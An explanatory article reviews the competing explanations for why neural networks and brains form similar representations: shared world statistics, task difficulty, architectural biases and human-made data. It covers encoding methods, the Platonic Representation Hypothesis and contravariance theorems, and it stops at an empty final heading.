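# Why neural networks and brains form similar representations: the competing explanations

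## What has been found, and the explanations on offer

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by adjustable connection weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or guessing the next word of a sentence. Engineers built most of these networks as useful products, without using brain data. Yet since 2014 neuroscientists have repeatedly found that activity inside such networks partly matches activity in human and monkey brains when the network and the brain receive the same pictures or sentences.

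Why this happens is still an open question. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) say the causes are unclear because earlier studies mostly used ready-made networks, which differ in design, training task and data all at once. The four main candidate explanations are the statistics of the world, the difficulty of the tasks, the design of the systems, and the human origin of the training data.

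### How to compare a network with a brain

A representation here means the pattern of activity with which a network layer or brain region responds to an input. For a photograph of a dog, a layer of 1,000 units gives a list of 1,000 numbers. A brain region also gives a list, whose entries may be firing rates from implanted electrodes, magnetic fields measured outside the skull (magnetoencephalography, or MEG), or blood-oxygen signals from small cubes of tissue called voxels (functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI). The two lists have different lengths, and no unit in the network has an obvious counterpart in the brain, so comparing them requires a rule for translating one list into the other.

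Researchers usually use a linear map to predict brain responses from a network's activity. An experimenter shows *n* images to the network and records the activity of its *d* units in a table *X*, with one row per image. A person views the same images in a scanner, and the responses of *m* voxels form a second table *Y*. The experimenter then finds a table of weights *W*, with *d* rows and *m* columns, that brings *XW* close to *Y*. This approximates each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units.

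There are often more units than images, in which case many different weightings fit the sample perfectly and predict new images badly. Ridge regression deals with this by penalising large weights:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \left\{ \lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 \right\} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

The first term in the braces is the prediction error, the second is the penalty, and *I* is the identity matrix. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the experimenter picks it by trying a range of values on the data used for fitting.

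Researchers then test the weights on images they didn't use for fitting. Commonly, they fit the weights on 80% of the images, predict the brain's responses to the other 20%, and do this five times, leaving out a different fifth each time. The encoding score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses. A score of 0 means the network's activity doesn't help predict the brain's responses, and 1 means the prediction is perfect.

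The comparison is restricted to linear maps because a more flexible map could do much of the computation itself, and the network would be credited with it. Raugel and colleagues define a representation as "linearly readable information", roughly what one further neuron could extract by weighting its inputs. A linear match is still a fairly lenient standard, since the map may stretch some directions of the network's activity and shrink others. The explainer *How can a neural network be like the brain?* contrasts it with two stricter standards: a one-to-one pairing of units with neurons, and a correspondence that preserves all the distances between responses.

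A raw encoding score is hard to interpret without knowing how noisy the recordings are. The same person reading the same sentence twice produces two different scans, so even a perfect model would score well below 1. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given that noise. Researchers often estimate it by predicting one person's brain responses from those of other people given the same input.

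*Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) compares language networks' scores with an estimated ceiling, found by predicting each reader's brain responses from those of the other readers. A middle layer of one network predicted fMRI responses with a low average correlation of 0.048, but the estimated ceiling was 0.060, so the network reached 80% of it. In the MEG recordings, the network scored 0.041, above the estimated ceiling of 0.020. A true ceiling can't be exceeded, but this kind of estimate can be too low because the other readers' recordings are noisy too.

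Ceilings also differ a lot between datasets. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) uses three sets of language recordings with ceilings of 0.32, 0.20 and 0.17, and cites a ceiling of 0.82 for electrode recordings from monkey visual cortex. A raw correlation of 0.16 would be half of the first ceiling, 94% of the third and about a fifth of the monkey ceiling. Some studies, including Raugel and colleagues', report the raw correlation without dividing it by a ceiling, so their numbers look much smaller.

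The main alternative to the linear map is representational similarity analysis, which needs no fitting. For every pair of inputs, the experimenter computes how differently the network responds to the two, and does the same for the brain. This gives two tables of pairwise differences, and the score is the correlation between them. The score is high when the same pairs produce similar responses in the network and in the brain, even if their individual units respond differently. A modest set of 108 sentences gives 5,778 pairs to compare.

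### The findings that raised the question

The landmark result in vision comes from Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They implanted electrodes in two macaques and recorded from 168 sites in inferior temporal cortex and 128 in area V4. Inferior temporal cortex is the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects, and V4 supplies its main cortical input. The animals looked at 5,760 images of objects in eight categories, such as faces, chairs and boats. The objects varied widely in position, size and pose, and appeared in front of unrelated scenes.

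Yamins and colleagues then tested nearly six thousand small convolutional networks on the same images. These networks all apply the same filters at every position in an image, but they varied in 57 design settings. The ones that sorted the objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better. The correlation between these two abilities was 0.55 among networks picked at random and 0.78 among networks selected for success at the task, though the selection used no neural data.

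They followed this up by building a larger, four-layer network, tuned on a separate set of objects and backgrounds until it recognised objects about as well as the monkeys' neurons allowed. Brain recordings entered only at the last step, in fitting the linear weights. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the typical inferior temporal site, nearly double the best earlier model, and the layer below predicted 51.7% in V4. (These figures are shares of variance, that is, squared correlations. On the scale that Schrimpf and colleagues use, 48.5% would be about 0.70.)

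In that study, Yamins and colleagues also tested whether the network matched the neurons only because both separate categories such as faces and chairs. They compared the network with a hypothetical model that encoded every category label perfectly and nothing else. This model predicted responses in inferior temporal cortex above chance but clearly worse than the network did, and it explained almost nothing in V4. So the neurons and the network have something in common beyond the categories.

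Schrimpf and colleagues later compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people who read short passages, read single sentences, or listened to stories. The models ranged from simple tables of word vectors to transformers, the network design behind today's chatbots, in which each word's representation depends on the words around it. The best model, a 2019 transformer called GPT2-xl, came close to 100% of the noise ceiling on the passages and the sentences, and reached 32% on the stories. The ceilings for the passages and sentences were low. A perfect score on the passages is a raw correlation of about 0.32, which accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the recordings.

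Two other results from that study have shaped the debate since. Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44), while skill at other language tasks, such as judging grammar or whether one sentence follows from another, was not linked to brain scores. Untrained networks, whose weights are still at their random starting values, also did surprisingly well. GPT2-xl averaged about 51% of the ceiling before training.

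Does the link with next-word prediction mean that the brain predicts words too? Schrimpf and colleagues lean that way. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022) supports them with recordings from nine people listening to a podcast, and reports signs of prediction before each word began. But the training task may matter for another reason. To predict words well, a network has to pick up all sorts of regularities in language, and those could be useful to a brain that predicts nothing. The title of a later paper puts the choice neatly: *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*

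Caucheteux and King trained more than thirty transformer designs from scratch on the same Dutch Wikipedia text, saving each network at about a hundred points during training. They compared these snapshots with fMRI and MEG recordings from 102 people reading 400 Dutch sentences. Because the training text was the same for every network, it could not explain differences in their encoding scores. The encoding score rose with the network's accuracy at predicting words, with a correlation of 0.77 for MEG and 0.57 for fMRI, and the middle layers matched the brain best. Random networks scored above chance here as well, at 0.019 in fMRI, about a third of the score of the best trained networks.

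### A partial match

Caucheteux and King found that language networks and brains converge only partially. Their most accurate networks, which predicted 46% of next words correctly, matched the brain less well than weaker ones did. In fMRI, the best match came at 32% accuracy. They suspect that word prediction is not quite the right objective, since the brain also does other things with a sentence. Vision networks left about half of the explainable variance at single sites in the monkey recordings unexplained.

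More recent work has looked for cases where the match fails. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, had 30 people read sentences built so that swapping a few words changed who did what to whom. For example, a cameraman brings equipment to a director in one sentence, and the director brings the cameraman to the equipment in another. Across all sentence pairs, the similarity between the transformers' representations of the two sentences correlated positively with the similarity between the brain's. Among pairs that shared most of their words, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.045. A model with a separate slot for each role in the sentence did better, but its correlation was still only 0.070.

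These results call for some caution because, oddly, people's own ratings of how similar the sentences were also had a correlation close to zero with the brain data on those pairs. The brain data therefore did not simply reflect what readers would say the sentences had in common. Critics doubt more broadly whether these scores measure similarity of representation at all, and the size of the match needs separate examination.

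### Four explanations

One explanation is that brains and networks learn from samples of the same world. Scenes and events have statistical regularities that hold for every observer. For example, edges continue behind obstacles, and wheels appear with cars. A brain and a network would both pick up these regularities, so their representations would come to resemble each other.

Another explanation is that the tasks limit which representations work. Most ways of organising visual information are inadequate for recognising an object from any angle and in any light. If only a few are adequate, evolution and engineering will tend to find similar ones.

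The systems may also have been alike from the start because they share inductive biases, which are features of a system's design that make it favour some solutions over others before it has seen data. Convolutional networks, for instance, go back to work by Yann LeCun in the late 1980s that was inspired by the physiology of the visual cortex, so some of the resemblance may come from their design.

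The last explanation is that networks could absorb human categories and interests from their training data. They learn from text people wrote, pictures people chose to take and labels people assigned.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Yamins and colleagues concluded that task success and a layered design both contributed to their result, and that neither was enough alone. The explanations predict different results when one factor is removed. An untrained network has only its architecture, so any match it shows cannot come from data or task success. If task difficulty causes the convergence, training the same network on the same images with an easier task should weaken the match. If the world's statistics are the main cause, a very different architecture should learn similar representations, and training on pictures from a camera that nobody aimed should produce about as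 close a match as training on holiday photographs. The human-data explanation predicts a weaker match with the unaimed pictures.

The explanations are hard to test separately. Replacing photographs with satellite images, for example, removes the human photographer but also changes the edges, textures and objects in the network's input, so a lower score would fit two of the explanations equally well.

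The reason for the similarity matters outside neuroscience because it affects whether people can expect an AI system's internal concepts to match human ones in unfamiliar situations, including for distinctions that people draw but seldom put into words. The match could well extend to these cases if it comes from the structure of the world, but if it comes from human-made data, it might fail where people have left little record.

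## Shared statistics of the world

The shared-statistics explanation is best supported for the earliest stage of vision. The regularities there are simple, such as neighbouring points in a photograph having similar brightness, and researchers can calculate from the images what a learner should find.

### Edge detectors from natural images

The primary visual cortex is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. It contains neurons called simple cells, each of which responds to an edge at a particular angle in a small part of the visual field. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that these cells arise because the cortex represents each image with as few active neurons as possible, an idea called sparse coding.

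In a sparse coding model, *x* is a small patch of an image, written as a list of pixel brightnesses, and *y* is the list of the neurons' activities. Each column of a table *W* holds the pattern that one neuron contributes to the description of the patch. Learning looks for the patterns and activities that minimise

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Wy \rVert^2 + \lambda S(y)$$

The first term measures how badly the active neurons together reconstruct the patch. The second term penalises activity, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Olshausen and Field trained their model on patches of natural photographs, without using any brain recordings. It learned short edges at various positions and angles, much like the ones that simple cells respond to most strongly.

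Other researchers obtained the same kind of edge detector from quite different theories. Some started from the idea that neurons transmit as much information as possible, and others simulated the way connections between neurons strengthen and weaken. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, showed that all these theories can take the form of a single learning rule:

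$$\Delta w \propto x\, f(w^\top x)$$

Here *w* is the list of weights on a neuron's incoming connections, and *wᵀx* is the total input the neuron receives from patch *x*. The function *f* turns that total into the size of the change in the weights. The theories differ in *f*, but its exact shape matters little. Brito and Gerstner tried ten functions on natural images, and seven produced edge detectors. The other three were a straight line and two symmetric curves.

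Because of how the images are structured, an edge-shaped filter responds weakly to most patches and very strongly to a few, more so than filters of other shapes. A learning rule that favours rare, strong responses will therefore learn edge-shaped filters, whatever its other details. Brito and Gerstner reached similar conclusions for models of hearing and of the next visual area.

The learning rule still matters to some extent. When they flipped the sign of the seven successful functions, the neurons learned random-looking patterns, because the rule now favoured features with the least extreme responses. They estimated that about half of all possible functions should be suitable for learning edges. So the statistics of natural images allow roughly two outcomes, and the learning rule determines which one occurs.

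Artificial networks trained to recognise objects also develop edge detectors in their first layer. But most of the findings that need explaining concern later stages, such as inferior temporal cortex and the deeper layers of networks. It is still unclear whether the same kind of calculation works there.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a much more general version of the argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They claim that networks converge on the same statistical model of the world as they become larger and more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the events behind them are the objects.

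The mathematical argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* starts with a simplified world in which separate events occur one after another, with certain probabilities. A learner receives only observations of these events in some modality, such as images or words. Each event always produces the same observation, which no other event produces.

The learner is a network that turns each observation *x* into a list of numbers, *f(x)*. During training it receives pairs of observations, some from events close together in time and others from moments picked independently. The network has to tell the two kinds of pair apart using only the dot product of the two observations' lists, computed by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Researchers widely use this method, called contrastive learning, for both images and sentences.

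Probability theory gives the best possible value of the dot product. Suppose that half the training pairs are of each kind. The odds that a pair of observations came from nearby events are then the probability that the two events occur together, divided by the probability of picking both independently. The logarithm of that ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

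For a perfectly trained network,

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \mathrm{PMI}(a,b) + c$$

The constant *c* accounts for details of the training, such as an unequal mix of the two kinds of pair. The result also requires the world to be smooth enough in a technical sense, because not every table of numbers can be written as a table of dot products.

For example, suppose a dog and a lead each appear with probability 0.1. If they were unrelated, they would appear together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If they actually appear together with probability 0.02, the ratio is 2 and the PMI is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose a surfboard also appears with probability 0.1, but appears together with the dog with probability 0.005. The ratio is then 0.5 and the PMI is about −0.69. A trained network will therefore represent dogs as more similar to leads than to surfboards.

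None of these numbers depends on whether the learner sees pictures or reads words. Each event has exactly one picture and one word, so the pictures occur together exactly as often as the words do, and as often as the events themselves. The PMI is the same in every case. It follows that a network *f* trained on images *x* and a network *g* trained on text *y* end up with the same similarities, apart from their constants:

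$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle - c_X = \mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \langle g(y_a), g(y_b) \rangle - c_Y$$

The two networks share the table of similarities between inputs, but their units can still be completely different, since many sets of lists give the same dot products. Representational similarity analysis compares such tables, and the constants do not affect the distances between inputs.

A brain also receives events through its senses, so it would have the same table if it learned in a comparable way. The proof covers only a family of contrastive learners, so it doesn't establish this for brains. Huh and colleagues discuss brains briefly and by analogy. They argue that brains and networks both have to extract the underlying structure of images, text and sounds, and that evolution shaped human vision for tasks similar to those engineers set for networks.

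The proof also describes a perfectly trained learner, which real networks only approximate. Huh and colleagues give three reasons why networks might get closer over time. Larger networks can represent more functions, so they are more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions among those that fit the data, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with network size. The third reason, that training on more tasks rules out more solutions, is a separate explanation with its own literature.

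Huh and colleagues illustrate the idea with colour. Earlier work had found that the distances between colour words in language models resemble the distances people perceive between the colours. The team reproduced this result, then mapped colours by how often they occur together in a set of small photographs. The maps from language models and photographs both roughly resembled a standard chart of human colour perception. This supports the argument in a simple case, though the comparison was with human judgements of colour, not brain recordings.

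Huh and colleagues also tested whether separate vision and language models agree. They gave the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, and counted how many of an item's nearest neighbours were the same in both. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and they leave open whether this is strong or weak. Gröger, Wen and Brbić have since recalibrated such scores in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

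### When observations lose information

The weakest point of the proof is its assumption that an observation preserves everything about the event. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the PMI is the same in every modality because of this assumption. Real senses and cameras don't satisfy it, because they miss some differences between events, and the same event can look different from one moment to the next.

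A network whose camera can't distinguish two events learns different similarities from one whose camera can. Suppose that red apples, green apples and pies each occur with probability 0.1. Red apples occur with pies with probability 0.02, so their PMI is log 2, or about 0.69. Green apples occur with pies with probability 0.01, as chance would predict, so their PMI is 0. A network with a colour camera learns these two similarities. In black-and-white pictures the two kinds of apple look the same, so "apple" has probability 0.2 and occurs with pies with probability 0.03. A network trained on those pictures learns a single similarity, log(0.03 / (0.2 × 0.1)) = log 1.5, or about 0.41.

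Huh and colleagues accept this limit. A description of a total solar eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to see one, and it is hard to draw a picture that means "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker claim, that two representations can agree only as far as the information shared by their inputs and the capacity of the networks allow. As a preliminary test, they had a language model shorten detailed image captions to various lengths. More detailed captions led to better agreement between language and vision models, as the weaker claim predicts.

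Human data suggest that the loss can be small for everyday scenes. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, researchers collected judgements of how similar scenes were, some based on images and some on sentences describing them. They used both sets to model the brain activity of eight other people who viewed the scenes. The image judgements correlated with activity in visual areas at 0.363, and the sentence judgements at 0.353. But people who judge sentences have also seen the world and may be imagining the scenes, so this doesn't show what could be learned from words alone.

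*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which networks come to share a statistical model of whatever produces their data, from a stronger one, in which they recover the structure of reality itself. The modest reading is probably the right one to apply to brains, because it is enough to explain a partial match between brains and networks. It is also consistent with the systematic differences between perceptual systems that *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites against strong claims of universality.

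### Dimensions that networks and brains share

If networks resemble brains because both model the same world, then the features that many different networks share should also be the ones they share with brains. Features peculiar to one network would come from its design or its random starting weights, so we would not expect to find them in brains.

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) tested this prediction on more than 200,000 dimensions of network activity, each a direction in which a layer's activity varies from image to image. They first discarded information about where in the image each feature appeared. They then extracted the dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds directions at right angles to each other and ranks them by how much of the variation each accounts for.

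They gave every dimension two scores. For universality, they predicted the dimension's responses to new images from the activity of each other network and took the median correlation between the predicted and actual responses. For brain similarity, they predicted the dimension's responses from the fMRI responses of eight people and took the mean correlation. This is the reverse of an encoding score, which predicts the brain from the network. Both scores used the same 872 photographs.

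The networks came in several sets, each varying one thing. One set contained 20 copies of a network with different starting weights. Another contained 19 networks with different architectures, all trained to classify the same collection of photographs. In a third, nine networks shared an architecture but had learned different tasks, such as naming objects, detecting how far an image had been rotated, or solving jigsaw puzzles. The last set was a control with 20 untrained networks.

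| What varied | Dimensions | Correlation of universality with brain similarity | Same, controlling for variance rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Starting weights, untrained | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

In the trained networks, most dimensions scored near zero on both universality and similarity to the brain, but a small group scored very high on both. Hardly any dimension was similar to the brain without also being universal. If brain-like features required a special architecture or task, there should have been many such dimensions.

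Dimensions that account for a lot of variation may be easier to detect in any other system, which would raise both scores together. The last column of the table therefore shows the correlation after controlling for a dimension's rank by variance. This control cut the correlation by more than half in two of the three trained sets. The remaining correlation was statistically significant, but a good part of the raw correlation is associated with variance.

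The untrained networks have the highest correlation in the table, but this doesn't weaken the argument. The correlation measures only whether the more universal dimensions were also the more brain-like ones, not how brain-like they were. The shared dimensions of untrained networks scored much lower on brain similarity than those of trained networks, and mostly tracked coarse features such as gradual changes in brightness across the image.

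Chen and Bonner confirmed the difference by comparing the 100 most universal dimensions in a late layer with the meanings of the images' captions. The correlation was 0.37 for trained networks and 0.05 for untrained ones. In the trained networks, the images fell into groups such as people, animals, food and sports. So regularities in the images are enough to give untrained networks something in common, but networks have to learn from those regularities before what they share looks much like the brain's representations.

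They also used representational similarity analysis to compare networks with the visual cortex, first using all of each network's dimensions and then only the 10 or 5 most universal ones. The trained networks matched the cortex slightly better with the reduced set. By this measure, fewer than 10 dimensions per network can therefore account for almost all of the match. But the measure depends heavily on high-variance dimensions, and universal dimensions tend to have high variance, so it could miss finer-grained similarity in the other dimensions.

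These results fit the shared-world explanation well, because changing the architecture or the task didn't change the pattern, but they don't prove it. Universality depends on which networks are compared, and Chen and Bonner point out that networks trained to count red pixels would all share a dimension irrelevant to a brain. The main sets of networks also learned from similar images, all photographs taken by people. But in a preliminary check, networks trained on separate collections of objects, scenes, faces and places still shared some dimensions, and these were again the most brain-like.

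Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, found a similar pattern with a different method and many more networks. For each of 162 vision models, they used 50 dimensions to describe the similarities among its representations of 22,248 object images. They then measured how reliably each dimension reappeared in the other models. Models whose dimensions were more universal were better at predicting recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques (a correlation of 0.74 across models) and human judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out (0.76).

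Mahner and colleagues also found that the more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted the macaque recordings better than the other half did. The universal half predicted 42% of the human choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. A dimension's universality was almost uncorrelated with its contribution to the model's overall similarity structure (the typical correlation was 0.08), so the concern about variance is weaker in this study.

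Mahner and colleagues think it plausible that universal dimensions reflect the visual world itself, but some of their results complicate that reading. A model's universality was unrelated to its size or accuracy, whereas the Platonic hypothesis predicts that larger and better models converge. Among 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, those that learned to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and one that learned to remove noise from images had the fewest. All 25 had access to the same statistics, so what a network learns from the world also depends on its task.

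Two smaller findings are consistent with the main result. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026), models that were more similar to other models also better matched a body-selective region of the visual cortex in each of eight people. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* describes 30 independently trained networks, 14 of which developed a shared way of organising concepts. Those 14 were closer to a human-based model of word meaning than the other 16.

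### Inputs on which networks agree

Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, asked which inputs produce a match between networks and brains, whereas the evidence above is about which dimensions or models match the brain. They developed a method for finding sentences and images that several high-performing networks represent in similar ways, and others that the networks represent differently. In both language and vision, the networks matched brains better on the inputs they represented similarly. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that networks resemble brains because both have converged on the same representations.

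Part of this result was predictable, because two networks that represent a set of sentences differently can't both match the brain perfectly, which limits their average match. The high-agreement inputs are more informative, because networks could agree with each other and all differ from the brain, but on those inputs they tended not to. The experiment still doesn't identify where the agreement comes from, since networks with similar training data would also agree most on inputs typical of that data.

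Later work complicates this picture. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) extends the approach of Hosseini and colleagues by measuring agreement for one input at a time and using it to pick inputs that raise or lower the similarity between vision and language models.

*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) also scores agreement input by input, but separately for brains and for networks. The images represented consistently across brains bore little relation to those represented consistently across vision networks, even in high-level visual cortex. If brains and networks had converged on one model of the visual world, the two sets of images should overlap more. Both studies can be right because they measure different things. Networks may match brains better on inputs where the networks agree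 with each other, even if brains agree most with each other on different inputs.

### Predictions for language models

The Platonic hypothesis also predicts that language models will match brains better if they are larger, more capable, or trained on a wider range of tasks. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023 to see whether the factors that supposedly make networks more similar to each other also make them more similar to the brain.

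Several studies support the prediction about size. Antonello and colleagues found that predictions of brain activity improve with the logarithm of a model's size, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Two other groups also found that larger models match the brain better. But larger models usually also produce more activation values, which gives a linear map more variables for fitting the brain data. Lin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions. With this control, the benefit of size shrank or reversed, and training may have contributed less in larger models.

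Results are similarly mixed on whether training on a wider range of tasks improves a model's match with brains. Instruction tuning trains a language model on many tasks phrased as requests, such as summarising a text or answering a question. Aw and colleagues found that it improved the match by 6% on average, but Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit after controlling for model size. Meek and colleagues found that further training on moral reasoning didn't consistently improve the match.

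López-Cardona and colleagues judge that the evidence supports the hypothesis overall, though they acknowledge that neither size nor skill at predicting words fully accounts for the match. The evidence on scale seems weaker than that judgment suggests. In another paper covered by the review, Hosseini's group found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child encounters, matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions. More text kept improving the models' word prediction but not their match with the brain. Similarly, Caucheteux and King's best word predictors matched brains less well than some weaker networks. The brain and the models may well share statistical regularities of language, but if so, the models seem to learn most of them from relatively little text, and further scaling mainly adds things that don't show up in the brain recordings.

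## Hard tasks that leave few solutions

Mahner and colleagues' results suggest that networks can learn different representations from the same images when trained on different tasks. Recognising objects in real scenes may be so difficult that only a few kinds of solution exist. If so, evolution and engineers could easily have found the same kind.

### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins (2021) argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more similar any two solutions are likely to be. They call this the contravariance principle and illustrate it with two tasks. A network that only has to tell apart two simple shapes on a plain grey background can do so in many ways, for instance by counting dark pixels if one shape is larger. A trick like that wouldn't help it sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet,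 a standard collection of labelled images in which objects appear at many angles and sizes.

Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. A therefore can't have more solutions than B, which is why they call the principle a tautology. But the remaining solutions needn't be alike. A task could have exactly two solutions that work in completely different ways. The claim about brains therefore also needs an argument that the solutions to a hard task resemble each other.

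Cao and Yamins argue partly by analogy with convergent evolution. Fins have evolved separately in several animal lineages, and they resemble each other in the ways that matter for swimming while differing in their details and histories. Cao and Yamins regard the design and training of a network as a comparable search. Engineers try out designs and training adjusts the weights, much as evolution shapes an animal's anatomy and learning adjusts its synapses. The two searches can arrive at similar solutions even if neither finds the best possible one.

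Animals may also share a structure because they inherited it or because their development allowed no alternative, even though a different structure would have worked equally well. An engineer starting from scratch might then find a different solution, and the resulting network wouldn't resemble the brain. Cao and Yamins accept this and present the principle as a heuristic for demanding tasks.

They have two reasons for thinking that object recognition is hard enough to leave few solutions. First, computer vision researchers tried many approaches that failed. Second, networks trained to recognize objects match the brain. There are vastly more ways to get the responses of monkey neurons wrong than right, so a network that predicts them without having learned from any brain data probably shares something important with the brain. This second reason is somewhat circular, since the difficulty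 of the task is supposed to explain the match and the match is evidence that the task is difficult. An independent measure of difficulty would help.

### From a linear match to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, propose such a measure and use it to prove that, under certain conditions, solutions to hard tasks must be alike. They distinguish two kinds of match. In a weak match, a linear map plus a constant for each unit converts the activity of a layer in network A into the activity of a layer in network B. Encoding scores test for this kind of match. In a strong match, each unit in A has its own counterpart in B, with the same activity apart from a scaling factor:

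$$\text{weak: } z^B = Tz^A + a \qquad\qquad \text{strong: } z^B_{\pi(j)} = \alpha_j\, z^A_j$$

Here *z* is the list of total inputs to the units in a layer, *T* is a table of weights, *a* is a list of constants, and π(*j*) is the unit in B that corresponds to unit *j* in A.

A weak match doesn't usually imply a strong one. Suppose a layer in A has two units with total inputs *z*₁ and *z*₂, and the layer in B has two units with total inputs *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *z*₁ − *z*₂. Each pair is a linear function of the other, so the linear match is perfect, but neither unit in A has a counterpart in B.

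The difference matters once the units produce their outputs. Many networks do this with a threshold, such as max(0, *z*), which turns negative inputs into zero. The outputs in A therefore change slope where *z*₁ or *z*₂ crosses zero, and the outputs in B change slope where *z*₁ + *z*₂ or *z*₁ − *z*₂ crosses zero. The next layer adds up weighted outputs, so it has kinks in the same places. A linear map can't move a kink, so the two networks will no longer match linearly in the next layer. If two networks do match linearly both before and after the threshold, their kinks must be in the same places, which means that the units themselves correspond.

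This reasoning applies only to units that affect the result. Yamins and Nayebi call a unit "used" if the task's inputs take it across its threshold and the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight. They then measure the difficulty of a task by the smallest number of used units, *m*, with which any network of a given design can do the task to a given accuracy. If a layer of network A has *d* units, and A and B match linearly in that layer and the next, then

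$$\text{share of units in A with a counterpart in B} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d}$$

For example, suppose a layer has *d* = 1,000 units and the task requires at least *m* = 600 of them. Any network that does the task uses at least 600 units in this layer, and every used unit has a counterpart in the other network, so at least 600/1,000, or 60%, of the units must match one to one. If an easier task requires only 50 units, the guarantee falls to 5%, even when the linear match is just as good. Widening the layer to 2,000 units also lowers the guarantee, to 30% for the original task.

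Real networks never match perfectly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version:

$$\text{share of units closely matched} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d} - \frac{(\lVert W \rVert\, \omega_1 + \omega_2)^2}{\kappa^2 d}$$

The errors of the linear match in the two layers are ω₁ and ω₂, ‖*W*‖ is the size of network B's weights between the layers, and κ is a constant that depends on the set of networks and on how close a match has to be. If the squared term divided by κ² is 100 in the example above, the guarantee drops from 600 units to 500. If it is 600 or more, there is no guarantee.

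Yamins and Nayebi didn't calculate κ for any actual network, so we can't yet calculate the bound for a network and a brain. The errors could easily be too large for the bound to be informative, since the linear match between vision networks and monkey neurons is far from perfect.

The theorem also doesn't extend directly to representational similarity analysis. If a network contains ten copies of the same unit, that unit has more influence on the distances between inputs, but a linear map can spread its weight across the copies. Two networks with the same set of distinct units can therefore look very different under representational similarity analysis. Yamins and Nayebi suggest removing this redundancy before comparing the networks.

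### How agreement spreads between layers

So far, we have assumed that two neighbouring layers match linearly. Yamins and Nayebi's "zippering" theorem explains why they might, starting only from agreement in the last layer.

The name comes from a pattern that Thobani and colleagues described in 2025. They compared networks that had learned to classify the same photographs from different random starting weights. The networks matched closely in their total inputs to each layer, less closely after the threshold, and closely again in the next layer, a little like the two sides of a zip meeting, parting and meeting again.

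The proof works backwards from the last layer. Each network computes its last layer's activity by adding up weighted outputs from the layer before. If the last layers of A and B agree, the same activity is a weighted sum of A's units and also of B's. Yamins and Nayebi show that two different sets of units almost never add up to the same activity if neither network has redundant units. The units in the second-to-last layer must therefore correspond one to one, apart from scaling. Since the networks then agree at that layer too, the same argument applies to the layer before it, and so on towards the input.

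There is an approximate version of this theorem too. If the last layer is *s*, then for an earlier layer *r* with *d*ᵣ units,

$$\text{share of units closely matched} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{e^2\, L_r^2 \cdots L_{s-1}^2}{(1-\theta)^2\, d_r}$$

The mismatch in the last layer is *e*, and θ is the required closeness of the match, with 1 being perfect. Each *L* limits how much the mismatch can grow when the argument moves back one layer. Suppose *e* = 1, θ = 0.9, every *L* is 2, and each layer has 1,000 units. One layer back, the theorem guarantees that at least 1 − 4/10, or 60%, of the units match closely. Two layers back, the bound is 1 − 16/10, which is below zero and guarantees nothing. The theorem can therefore explain agreement deep inside a network only if the last layers agree very closely or the errors grow very little.

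### What the proofs assume about brains

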